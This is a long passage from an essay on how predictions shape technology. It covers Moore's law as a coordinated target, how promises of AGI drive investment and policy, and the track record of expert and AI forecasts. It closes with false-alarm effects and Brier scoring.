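Researchers in the sociology of expectations study what people do with a prediction, whether or not it is right. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, call this looking at the future rather than into it. They argue that promises matter most before a technology is on sale, when backers must keep funding something nobody has yet shown to be useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, add that shared expectations help people decide which roles to take on and what to prepare for.

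Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, argued that people convert promises into requirements, an idea he later developed with Arie Rip. Suppose the head of an AI company promises AI that can do most office work by 2030. The promise attracts investors, whose money pays for computers and staff. Rivals then have to decide whether to follow. Once several companies are competing, they treat 2030 as a deadline in their budgets and hiring plans. If the AI still makes too many mistakes in 2029, managers treat this as a problem that needs more money, although an outsider might take it as a sign that the promise was wrong. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, describe similar cycles from promise to requirement to funded project.

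A rival can join the race without believing the promise. Suppose its managers think there is only a 20 per cent chance that office AI will work by 2030. Competing would cost $1 billion, and staying out would cost $10 billion in lost business if the AI does work. The expected loss from staying out is

0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion

so they compete. Their decision also makes their own estimate out of date, since one more company is now trying.

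None of this guarantees the promised result. One of van Lente's cases was the race to develop high-definition television. Japan's lead prompted European companies and governments to develop their own analogue standard, which they abandoned in 1993 as digital television overtook it. The Expectations Network, a group of researchers founded in 2002, observes that early hype often far exceeds what a new field eventually delivers.

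A prediction can even raise its own chances considerably and still be much too confident. Suppose the chance of office AI by 2030 is

p = 0.1 + 0.5q

where q is the chance that investors give it. If a forecaster persuades them that it is 90 per cent likely, the real chance rises to 55 per cent. Only a forecast of 20 per cent would still be right after investors had acted on it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast with this property exists under fairly general conditions, so publishing a forecast doesn't have to spoil it.

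### Moore's law as a target

Moore's law is the best-documented case of a prediction that became a target. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip company Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year, from about 64 to 65,000 by 1975. He was right, though probably no one was working to meet his forecast. When Mollick (2006), who traced the law's history, asked him about the revised forecast he made in 1975, Moore said, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it."

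In that forecast, Moore expected doubling to slow to every two years by about 1980. He thought a new kind of memory chip would leave designers little room for improvement. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disturbed them, and the slowdown came almost at once. Mollick argues that the law looks like a single accurate prediction partly because people revised it whenever the industry changed.

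Companies that fell behind the pace then lost sales to competitors. In the late 1970s, American companies delayed their next memory chips while they tested advanced techniques. Previously, this would only have slowed the whole industry. But Japanese companies improved their existing designs, reached the market almost two years earlier, and by 1983 controlled three-quarters of the world market for that type of chip.

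Intel also depended on other companies for materials and machines, which had to be ready when its new designs were. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped to set up its "roadmaps", shared schedules of what each supplier would need to achieve. *International Technology Roadmaps* (Spencer and Seidel, 2004) describes a workshop that Moore chaired in Texas in November 1992. About 200 people from companies, universities and government set requirements for the next five generations of chips, up to 2007. They also divided up the cost of processing a silicon wafer, allowing 35 per cent for lithography, the process that prints circuits on it.

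When the group updated the roadmap in 1994, it assumed that Moore's law would hold for another 15 years. Many experts doubted this, but the planners couldn't agree on a slower rate, so they kept the old one, which had by then become a requirement.

*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2018) gives the time between generations of chip-making technology. Each generation roughly halved the area of a circuit element, so the intervals imply very different rates of progress.

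| Period | Time between generations | Growth in density over 12 years at that pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s to mid-1990s | About 3 years | 16-fold |
| Mid-1990s to 2014 | About 2 years | 64-fold |
| After 2014, at Intel | Nearly 4 years | About 8-fold |

The acceleration followed the roadmaps, and Flamm thinks coordination apparently caused it. He describes another possible cause. By 1991, Intel had fallen about three years behind the leading memory manufacturers. It was introducing new generations every two years to close the gap, which it did in 1997. Intel might have kept up that pace without a roadmap.

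### What coordination could not do

A roadmap can ensure that a new printing machine, the chemicals it needs and the factory around it are ready in the same year. Without one, each supplier might wait for the others. But the 1992 roadmap did not keep chipmakers to all its targets. It projected that the smallest features on a chip would shrink to 0.10 micrometres by 2007, and chipmakers got there around 2004. It also projected 16-gigabit memory chips by 2007, but the ones on sale that year held one or two gigabits. The roadmap had assumed that these chips would grow to 1,000 square millimetres, but manufacturers found it cheaper to keep them small.

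Physical limits are harder to overcome than cost. The *Nature* article *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016) reported that the industry was about to abandon its pursuit of the law. Chipmakers had as much reason as ever to keep up the pace, but chip features were now so small that shrinking them further was extremely difficult. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* credits the decades of progress to engineers and companies who worked to keep the prediction true, and says none of it was inevitable.

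The planners of 1994 also knew that their goal was physically possible. Spencer and Seidel note that researchers had already made a working transistor about as small as any on the roadmap. AI companies have no equivalent demonstration. The human brain proves that general intelligence can exist, but not that anyone can build it with today's methods.

AI companies can still coordinate suppliers of chips, buildings and electricity around an expected date, and they also set their own targets. In October 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, but that it might completely fail to meet these targets. The trend lines discussed earlier depend partly on such plans, because progress has required ever more computing power and investors decide whether to pay for it. A forecaster who extends those lines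 is therefore also predicting what investors will do, and the forecast may influence them.

### Investment and contracts

The belief that AI was inevitable helped create OpenAI, a major competitor to Google. In a May 2015 email that became public through a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. They founded OpenAI that December. The email supports a claim by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, that people who fear AI have done as much as anyone to speed it up.

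Investors have also paid directly for predictions. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, promised to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. By March 2025 investors valued it at about $30 billion. That valuation can't have been based on sales, though it may have reflected Sutskever's reputation as much as any belief about when superintelligence would arrive. The effect of predictions on valuations is much harder to isolate for OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn billions of dollars from existing products.

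Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, a claim about AGI could have financial consequences whether or not it persuaded the public. The agreement limited Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the companies needed a definition. According to *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025), a leaked document defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 the companies agreed that independent experts would have to verify any announcement that OpenAI had reached AGI.

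The evidence is weaker for Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres. At its launch at the White House in January 2025, the investor Masayoshi Son said that "AGI is coming very, very soon". Hanna and Bender conclude that promises of AGI motivated the project. Son's statement is good evidence of how he justified the project in public, but data centres also run the chatbots that companies sell now, and he could have wanted to build them for that reason alone.

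### Speeches, bills and a vice president

The clearest influence on a politician's words came in September 2023, when European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen, speaking to the European Parliament, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". Researchers and company heads had signed the warning that May at the request of the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) cite the speech in a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI.

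They also cite SB 1047, a California bill that the same nonprofit helped draft. It would have required safety tests and made companies liable for some disasters, and its supporters wanted to prevent harm from models "not yet known to exist". People who made predictions also helped write the bill, so the link between the two is well documented. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

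Bareis and colleagues go further and say that Vice President JD Vance's links to the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy. This is hard to believe of Andreessen, who has campaigned against AI regulation and the fears behind it.

Vance is the best-known official to have read *AI 2027*, as he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. *AI 2027* was meant to make readers take the danger of a race seriously. Vance apparently took the race seriously, but as a reason to doubt that a pause would work. No known American policy can be traced to his reading of it.

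Two other links between predictions and policy remain allegations. Hanna and Bender say that promises of AGI helped motivate a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025 and the Senate rejected 99 to 1. The ban's supporters, however, mostly argued that companies shouldn't have to follow 50 sets of rules. The AI Now Institute connects fears about powerful AI to American limits on chip exports to China. But the first broad limits came in October 2022, before ChatGPT, and officials justified them mainly by citing the military uses of advanced computing.

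### The argument to end all other arguments

The AI Now Institute is more persuasive about how people use AGI as an argument. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", because a technology that might solve everything seems to deserve priority over anything else. Its main example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed concern about data centres' harm to the climate. He argued that people are bad at cooperating on climate change and that AI has a better chance of solving it. The institute says that people who offered technical fixes in the past at least had to explain how the fixes would work, whereas promoters of AGI can leave the details to the AGI.

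A simple calculation shows what such an argument leaves out. Suppose a group of data centres does one unit of climate damage, and AGI would prevent 1,000 units. Even a 1 per cent chance of AGI seems to justify building them, since

0.01 × 1,000 = 10

But AGI might arrive without these data centres. They justify their harm to the climate only if they raise the chance of AGI by more than 0.1 percentage points, and someone would have to argue that they do.

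The institute exaggerates too when it says that AI companies constantly claim AGI is weeks or months away. Its own references include Demis Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years. It also treats talk of extinction as another way of promoting AI, which doesn't explain why some people who fear extinction want to ban the technology.

Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, makes a related complaint about governments, contrasting their interest in AGI with AI researchers' doubts about current methods in the 2025 survey mentioned earlier. He warns of "generality debt", in which people put off difficult decisions because they expect a general technology to make them easier. He points out that Ben Buchanan, President Biden's adviser on AI, and the journalist Ezra Klein used several definitions of AGI in a single conversation. They began with AI that could do almost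 anything a person can do at a computer and ended with systems that can replace people in demanding jobs. Salvaggio thinks this last definition is so broad that it would include a calculator.

The survey doesn't support Salvaggio's title, however, because it didn't ask about dates. He also has no comparable survey of policymakers. Some policymakers regard the timing as uncertain. An opinion piece in TIME recalls that Senator Richard Blumenthal called it "the 64 billion dollar question". An official can also sensibly prepare for something most experts think unlikely, as governments do for pandemics.

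In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare three visions of the future and the policies each one supports. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it soon, wants governments to be able to halt AI development worldwide. Andreessen expects AI to bring abundance and sees regulation as an obstacle. The Distributed AI Research Institute focuses on people already harmed by technology and defends their right to refuse it.

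Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three visions treat the course of AI as fixed and so narrow the range of policies that governments consider. Their own evidence suggests that not all of them do. They say that the Distributed AI Research Institute does not consider AI inevitable, and people who want to halt AI must think it can be halted. Oldenburg and Papyshev also read only one text from each group, and those texts can't show which vision influenced a government. Officials may equally choose a policy first and then adopt the vision that justifies it.

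### Do officials respond to forecasts or to AI itself?

Another explanation is that officials respond mainly to what AI can already do. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act contained little about general-purpose models, and legislators greatly expanded the rules for such models after seeing what ChatGPT could do. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation should rest on an empirical analysis of AI systems and their capabilities.

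The influence of warnings about AI is hard to separate from the influence of new models because the two often arrive together. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, and a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI followed in May. A politician who became worried that spring could have been responding to the model, the warnings or both.

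Rules based on measurements can also depend on predictions. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Regulators can estimate that number, but they need a theory about what larger models will be able to do to infer danger from it. Researchers could learn more about whether officials respond to forecasts or to AI's capabilities from cases in which one changed sharply and the other didn't. If officials respond to capabilities, a surprising test result should change policy even when no prominent person comments on it.

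### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Merton also described the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy, a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. In a variation on the earlier example, suppose the chance of an AI disaster is

p = 0.6 − 0.5q

where q is the chance that governments give it. If a forecaster convinces them that disaster is 80 per cent likely, they act and the chance falls to 20 per cent. The disaster will then probably not happen, and many people will conclude that the forecaster was wrong.

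The year 2000 computer problem arose because many programs stored years as two digits and could mistake 2000 for 1900. After warnings about the fault, governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide finding and correcting it. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people decided the danger had been a hoax.

A quiet New Year was weak evidence about whether experts had exaggerated the danger. Suppose the chance of a quiet New Year was 90 per cent if the danger was real and engineers had dealt with it, and 99 per cent if experts had exaggerated it. A quiet New Year would then have been only 1.1 times as likely under the second explanation.

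Systems that nobody had corrected provide better evidence. The fault was real, since a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated patients' ages in early 2000 and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome. But the economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had spent little on preparation also had few serious problems. Some of them had fewer computers or used software that suppliers had already corrected, but their experience suggests that much of the money was spent on faults that people could have fixed as they appeared.

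Anthropic made a much smaller response to a warning in November 2026, when it announced a delay until January in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. Dario Amodei wanted more time to improve security and alignment, and said that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic was therefore acting on a prediction about future models. It also said it would experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

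The AI Futures Project expected Anthropic's six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the delay's length. Anthropic continued smaller-scale research during the delay, and its competitors had made no matching pause. If AI causes no disaster in 2027, nobody will be able to show that those two or three days prevented one. The delay could matter more than estimated if Anthropic uses the time to fix a serious weakness, or if other companies follow its example.

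People who warn about AI could make their warnings easier to judge by saying in advance what would happen if nobody acted. Engineers did this for the Y2K bug by setting the clocks forward on uncorrected copies of their systems and recording which ones failed. Evaluators can similarly test an AI model in isolation before its developer adds safeguards. If the model attempts something dangerous in that test and the public version does not, that is some evidence that the safeguards prevented real harm.

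## How confident predictions have turned out

Few forecasters arrange a test like the one the Y2K engineers ran. Most name a date, and their predictions can't be checked until it arrives. Many of those dates have now passed. In politics and economics, where the record is longest, the forecasters who sounded surest were not right more often than others, but in AI, whether they were right more often depends on what they were sure about.

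### Tetlock's experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost twenty years collecting forecasts from people who comment on politics and economics for a living, and published the results in a book in 2005. He collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *The guessing game*, a WNYC Studios radio interview. Tetlock gave the experts three possible outcomes for each event. In an example from *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of the book, a government might lose ground at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. The experts divided ten points among the outcomes to show how likely they thought each was, so Tetlock could compare their probabilities with what happened.

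The experts in Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting were badly overconfident. The statistician Nate Silver reports in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that about 15 per cent of the events they had called impossible happened, and about 25 per cent of those they had called certain did not.

*Why pundits get things wrong* reports that a doctorate, policy experience and access to classified information made no difference to experts' accuracy, but that the more media attention experts received, the worse their forecasts were. This may be because journalists chose experts who were already overconfident, rather than because the attention made them less accurate. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock says that an expert who wants media attention shouldn't be diffident.

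Tetlock found that an expert's style of thinking was a better guide to accuracy. The experts he called "hedgehogs", who explained everything by one big idea, did worse than the "foxes", who combined many ideas and changed their minds more easily. Hedgehogs did worst on long-term questions in their own field. This should caution anyone who has spent a career on one theory of intelligence, whether that theory implies that AGI is close or impossible.

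People often cite the study as proof that experts know nothing. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of the book, objects that non-experts did even worse. Simple algorithms made better predictions than both groups.

### Ninety-five dates for AI

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. The dates often differed by fifty years, but 34 of them were 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. One explanation is that a forecast of about twenty years makes a researcher's work sound important, and the researcher can expect to retire before anyone checks the forecast.

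Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same data, found almost no correlation between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was.

The paper's best-known result, that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, came from a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the database had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, so the inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, was counted as both an expert and a non-expert. They accepted the correction, and when Armstrong sorted the predictions properly, 54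 per cent of those by AGI researchers lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent of those by other AI researchers.

Fifteen of the dates had already passed without human-level AI. These failed predictions were set about as far ahead as the ones still open, so later forecasters had apparently not learned from the failures to choose longer intervals. The later dates could still be right, because "twenty years from now" can be false in 1965 and true in 2012. The analysis compared dates, not tone, so it can't show whether the more confident forecasters did worse.

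AI Impacts found that people who made public statements gave earlier dates than similar people who answered surveys. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled the audience of a lecture series in London, and most expected human-level AI to take 50 years or more (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019, *Forecasting Transformative AI*). AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that Michie's 63 respondents were apparently more pessimistic than the six early public statements in the database. The respondents' predictions were also closer to the truth, though they are rarely quoted.

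### Famous promises and famous denials

The predictions people do quote include mistakes in both directions.

| Speaker | Wording | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, AI pioneers, 1958 | A computer "will be the world's chess champion" and will prove an important new theorem | Within ten years | A computer beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, 1954 | It is "not too much to expect" electricity "too cheap to meter" | Our children's lifetimes | Households still pay by the meter |
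| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | It is "completely obvious" that deep learning will do better than radiologists | Five years, perhaps ten | American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | "Very confident" of Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla began a small service in 2025, with a human monitor in the car |
| Ernest Rutherford, physicist, 1933 | Anyone who looks for power from atoms is talking "moonshine" | None | Physicists ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942 |
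| Yann LeCun, AI researcher, 2022 | A model trained on text, even "GPT-5000", will never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Never | Chatbots could explain this by 2023 |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | Called a forecast of rapid AI progress in mathematics "pure fantasy" | None | AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 |

Simon and Newell's chess prediction came true 29 years later than they said it would. They also predicted that computers would write music that critics admired and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Musk was wrong about Tesla, although Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The predictions about chess and driverless cars were right about what was possible but wrong about how long it would take or who would do it.

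People remember Strauss's prediction as more certain than it was. They quote "too cheap to meter" but leave out his hedge, "It is not too much to expect." They also forget Hinton's "perhaps ten" years, though his advice that people should stop training radiologists would have been wrong even with that hedge.

Rutherford and LeCun made a different kind of mistake. Each had a reason why the known methods would not work, but did not allow enough for methods or results he hadn't seen. Rutherford knew that firing particles at atoms used more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of his speech and soon thought of the chain reaction, which solved that problem. A denial without a date does not allow for such a discovery. In 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that language models "still can't compete" with the best human forecasters. That claim was about the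 present and was probably true, so he could update it a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) without much embarrassment.

### Why a list of mistakes proves little

All these speakers were famous and most were emphatic, which is why people remember them. Suppose 300 in every 1,000 predictions fail, whether they are confident or hedged. If people remember one in ten of the confident failures and one in a hundred of the hedged ones, a list of remembered failures from 1,000 predictions of each kind will contain 30 confident ones and 3 hedged ones. Confidence will seem to make predictions less accurate, even though both kinds fail equally often.

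Public scorecards of AI predictions give different success rates depending on which predictions they include. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it calls the "loudest" ones. By September 2026 it had settled five, and only the prediction that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 had come true. The State of AI Report, which has published about ten predictions a year since 2018, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, so 48 per cent were full hits. The same team chooses the predictions and grades them, so this isn't a neutral sample either, but the team committed to a list before it knew the results.

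Grading forecasts as hit or miss also hides how far off they were. The ledger lists Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 as a miss, and the grade would be the same if AI still wrote no code.

### What forecasters missed

The larger mistake of the past few years has been to expect too little of AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 people for a tournament on long-term risks, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records on other questions. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall and beat educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that the superforecasters underestimated it most. On average,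 superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent.

Later forecasts fell short in the same way. The table draws on the institute's reports and Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

| Quantity | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, August 2025) | 94% by September 2026 |
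| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (median expert) | 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Longest task AI completes 80 per cent of the time, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (median expert, spring 2026) | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| First solution to a famous unsolved mathematics problem | 2054 (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

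Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more optimistic than most, but AI exceeded it by so much that the test is now saturated. The best models score too high for their scores to distinguish them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts had expected AI to need until the end of 2030 to reach 33 per cent on LiveCodeBench Pro.

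Todd concludes that only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected within six months usually arrived in six to 18 months. This conclusion suits Todd's earlier position, argued in 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. But the figures are public, and Todd's own forecasts were among those that proved too low.

In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. A year earlier Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts, asked a similar question in the same season, put the chance at 20 per cent by 2030. Armstrong and Sotala had used another Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, as an example of a breakthrough that nobody could sensibly date. They argued that effort is fairly predictable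 but insight isn't. The low odds forecasters gave before the Navier–Stokes result suggest that Armstrong and Sotala were right about insight.

### How the forecasters have changed their minds

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the institute runs, puts questions to the same people again and again. As Sarma and colleagues point out, this may help to separate real changes of opinion from noise. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these average ratings from people who answered both times:

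| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The superforecasters started out more sceptical than the experts and changed their answers about twice as much. But 74 per cent of individuals stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

The panel's forecast of AGI is later than its headline suggests. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, *if* that happens, 2050 as the middle date. The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly

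0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

and the date by which AGI is as likely as not falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065. The question also asks about other panellists' future opinions, a format that has caused trouble before. Comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute had to correct its report of another question after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed answers of this kind. All these forecasts date from before the mathematical results of the autumn.

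Those results helped change the mind of the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had earlier given AGI a 60 per cent chance by 2040, according to the Limitless Podcast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) writes that earlier in the year superintelligence had seemed at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel argues that AI excels at well-defined problems with checkable answers, and that AI research has more of these than mathematics does, because a company can profit from a better training method without understanding why it works.

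Patel is more persuasive than someone who always expected this, having argued for a year and a half that models are held back by their inability to learn on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel still rejects the idea that current models could automate all office work. But Patel's change of mind shows only that Patel found the evidence convincing, and the forecast for 2030 could turn out as wrong as the one it replaced.

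### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to grade them. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this in February 2026 and reached the overall figure of 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, later 75 per cent. The details are more uneven:

- **Programming:** The scenario had AI scoring 85 per cent on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025. The best score was 74.5 per cent.
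- **Revenue:** OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.
- **Competition:** The leading company had a lead of three to nine months in the story. In reality the lead was two months at most.
- **Everyday use:** The authors expected AI assistants to be unreliable and to struggle to find users in 2025, and they were right.

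The overall score depends on how the results are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged theirs by category, because seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. The individual results had a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. Progress on time horizons was 104 per cent of the predicted pace by the curve that the authors' model should have produced, but 66 per cent by the mistaken curve they published, the only one readers saw in 2025. In a comment on the website Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that another low grade, for how much AI speeds up AI research, came mostly from a revised estimate of the starting point.

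By November the scenario seemed too slow on that measure. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings at Anthropic that AI was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast, a level the scenario does not reach until five months later.

This is a good record so far for a scenario that its own authors considered fast, but it mostly covers money, computing power and benchmarks. The scenario became famous for predicting that AI would become superintelligent and turn on its makers. The dates for those predictions have not arrived, and accurate revenue predictions are weak evidence of what goals a future AI will have. Similarly, *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of Leopold Aschenbrenner's eight major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, and four open or too early to grade.

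### Capability and its effects

Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities have been more accurate about its effects. Todd, like most forecasters, expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found a similar pattern in 69 settled questions from a set that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and slightly overestimated economic indicators, although chance could explain the economic error.

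Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows the difference between automating a task and replacing a worker. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, so a hospital may still need all its radiologists even if a program reads scans well. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

Questions about work often blur the same distinction, between what AI could do and what people do with it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked 164 people at AI conferences in 2018 how much paid work AI could feasibly do. The median answer was 40 per cent of tasks within five years. Todd reports that by the end of 2025, people were using AI for 5.7 per cent of work tasks, somewhat more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected. The two findings are compatible because the 40 per cent refers only to feasibility. That estimate is hard to check, since no one has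 tried to automate every task that might be feasible.

Enthusiasts can cite AI's progress in mathematics as evidence that they were right, and sceptics can cite employment figures. Sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect capable AI to spread slowly through the economy, have a better record than those who said that language models would never be capable. But effects come after capabilities, and most of the capabilities in question are less than a year old. Employment figures for 2026 show little change, but it is too early to tell whether the effects will be small or only late.

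### After a missed date

If 2027 ends without superintelligence, people may take the next warning less seriously. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described laboratory experiments in which he told volunteers to expect an electric shock and then cancelled it. When he repeated the warning, they showed weaker physical signs of fear. He called this loss of credibility the false alarm effect.

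Studies of real disasters found a weaker and less regular effect. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes in 1996 and found that earlier unnecessary evacuation orders had little influence on whether they left. People seemed to accept that storms change course. Tornado research gives Breznitz more support. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes kill and injure more people in areas with more false alarms, though such areas may differ in other ways. Joseph Ripberger and colleagues found in 2015 that people trusted the weather service less if they thought it gave many false alarms or missed many tornadoes, so wrongly denying a danger may also reduce trust.

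No known study has tested the effect with AI forecasts. One important difference from storm warnings is that everyone can see when a hurricane has turned out to sea, but no comparable event shows that a predicted danger from AI has passed. A person who is told in 2028 that the danger is now expected in 2031 may feel deceived even if the forecaster is being honest.

How much trust a forecaster ought to lose depends on how sure they were. Suppose a forecaster gives office AI a 40 per cent chance by 2030 and a sceptic gives it 10 per cent. If it doesn't arrive, the forecaster had put the chance of that outcome at 60 per cent and the sceptic at 90. A listener who had trusted them equally should now favour the sceptic by

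0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5

to one. If the forecaster had said 95 per cent, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.05, or 18 to one.

This calculation is impossible when a warning doesn't include a probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. If no takeover has happened by the end of 2027, his defenders can point to the word "potential" and say he was never wrong, while his critics will probably count the warning as a false alarm.

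In *The Future Doesn't Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz responded to the September warnings by calling humanity's record of predicting disruptive events "abysmal" and advising readers not to panic. Her example is a claim of "more than a 10% chance" that AI will destroy humanity by 2030, which wrongly combines Evan Hubinger's figure for the next ten years with Jacob Coxon's earlier date. A bad record is a good reason to doubt any particular date, but not to expect that nothing will happen, because the record includes Rutherford as well as Strauss. Armstrong and Sotala concluded, more carefully, that people should be much less certain about when AI will arrive, which makes both very early and very late dates harder to rule out.

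Stating probabilities may also help people keep heeding warnings after false alarms. In an experiment published in 2015, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide whether to salt a town's roads, with advice from a computer that sometimes gave false alarms. Slightly reducing the false alarms did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost led them to follow it more often and make better decisions.

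### Keeping score

Recorded probabilities also make it possible to grade forecasters fairly. The usual method is the squared penalty applied earlier to the two stock advisers, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For a single yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

B = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. These are the possible scores for three forecasts of AI that can do most office work by 2030:

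| Forecast | Score if it arrives | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the true chance is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will do it. I have no doubt" (100%) | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| "Almost certainly not" (5%) | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

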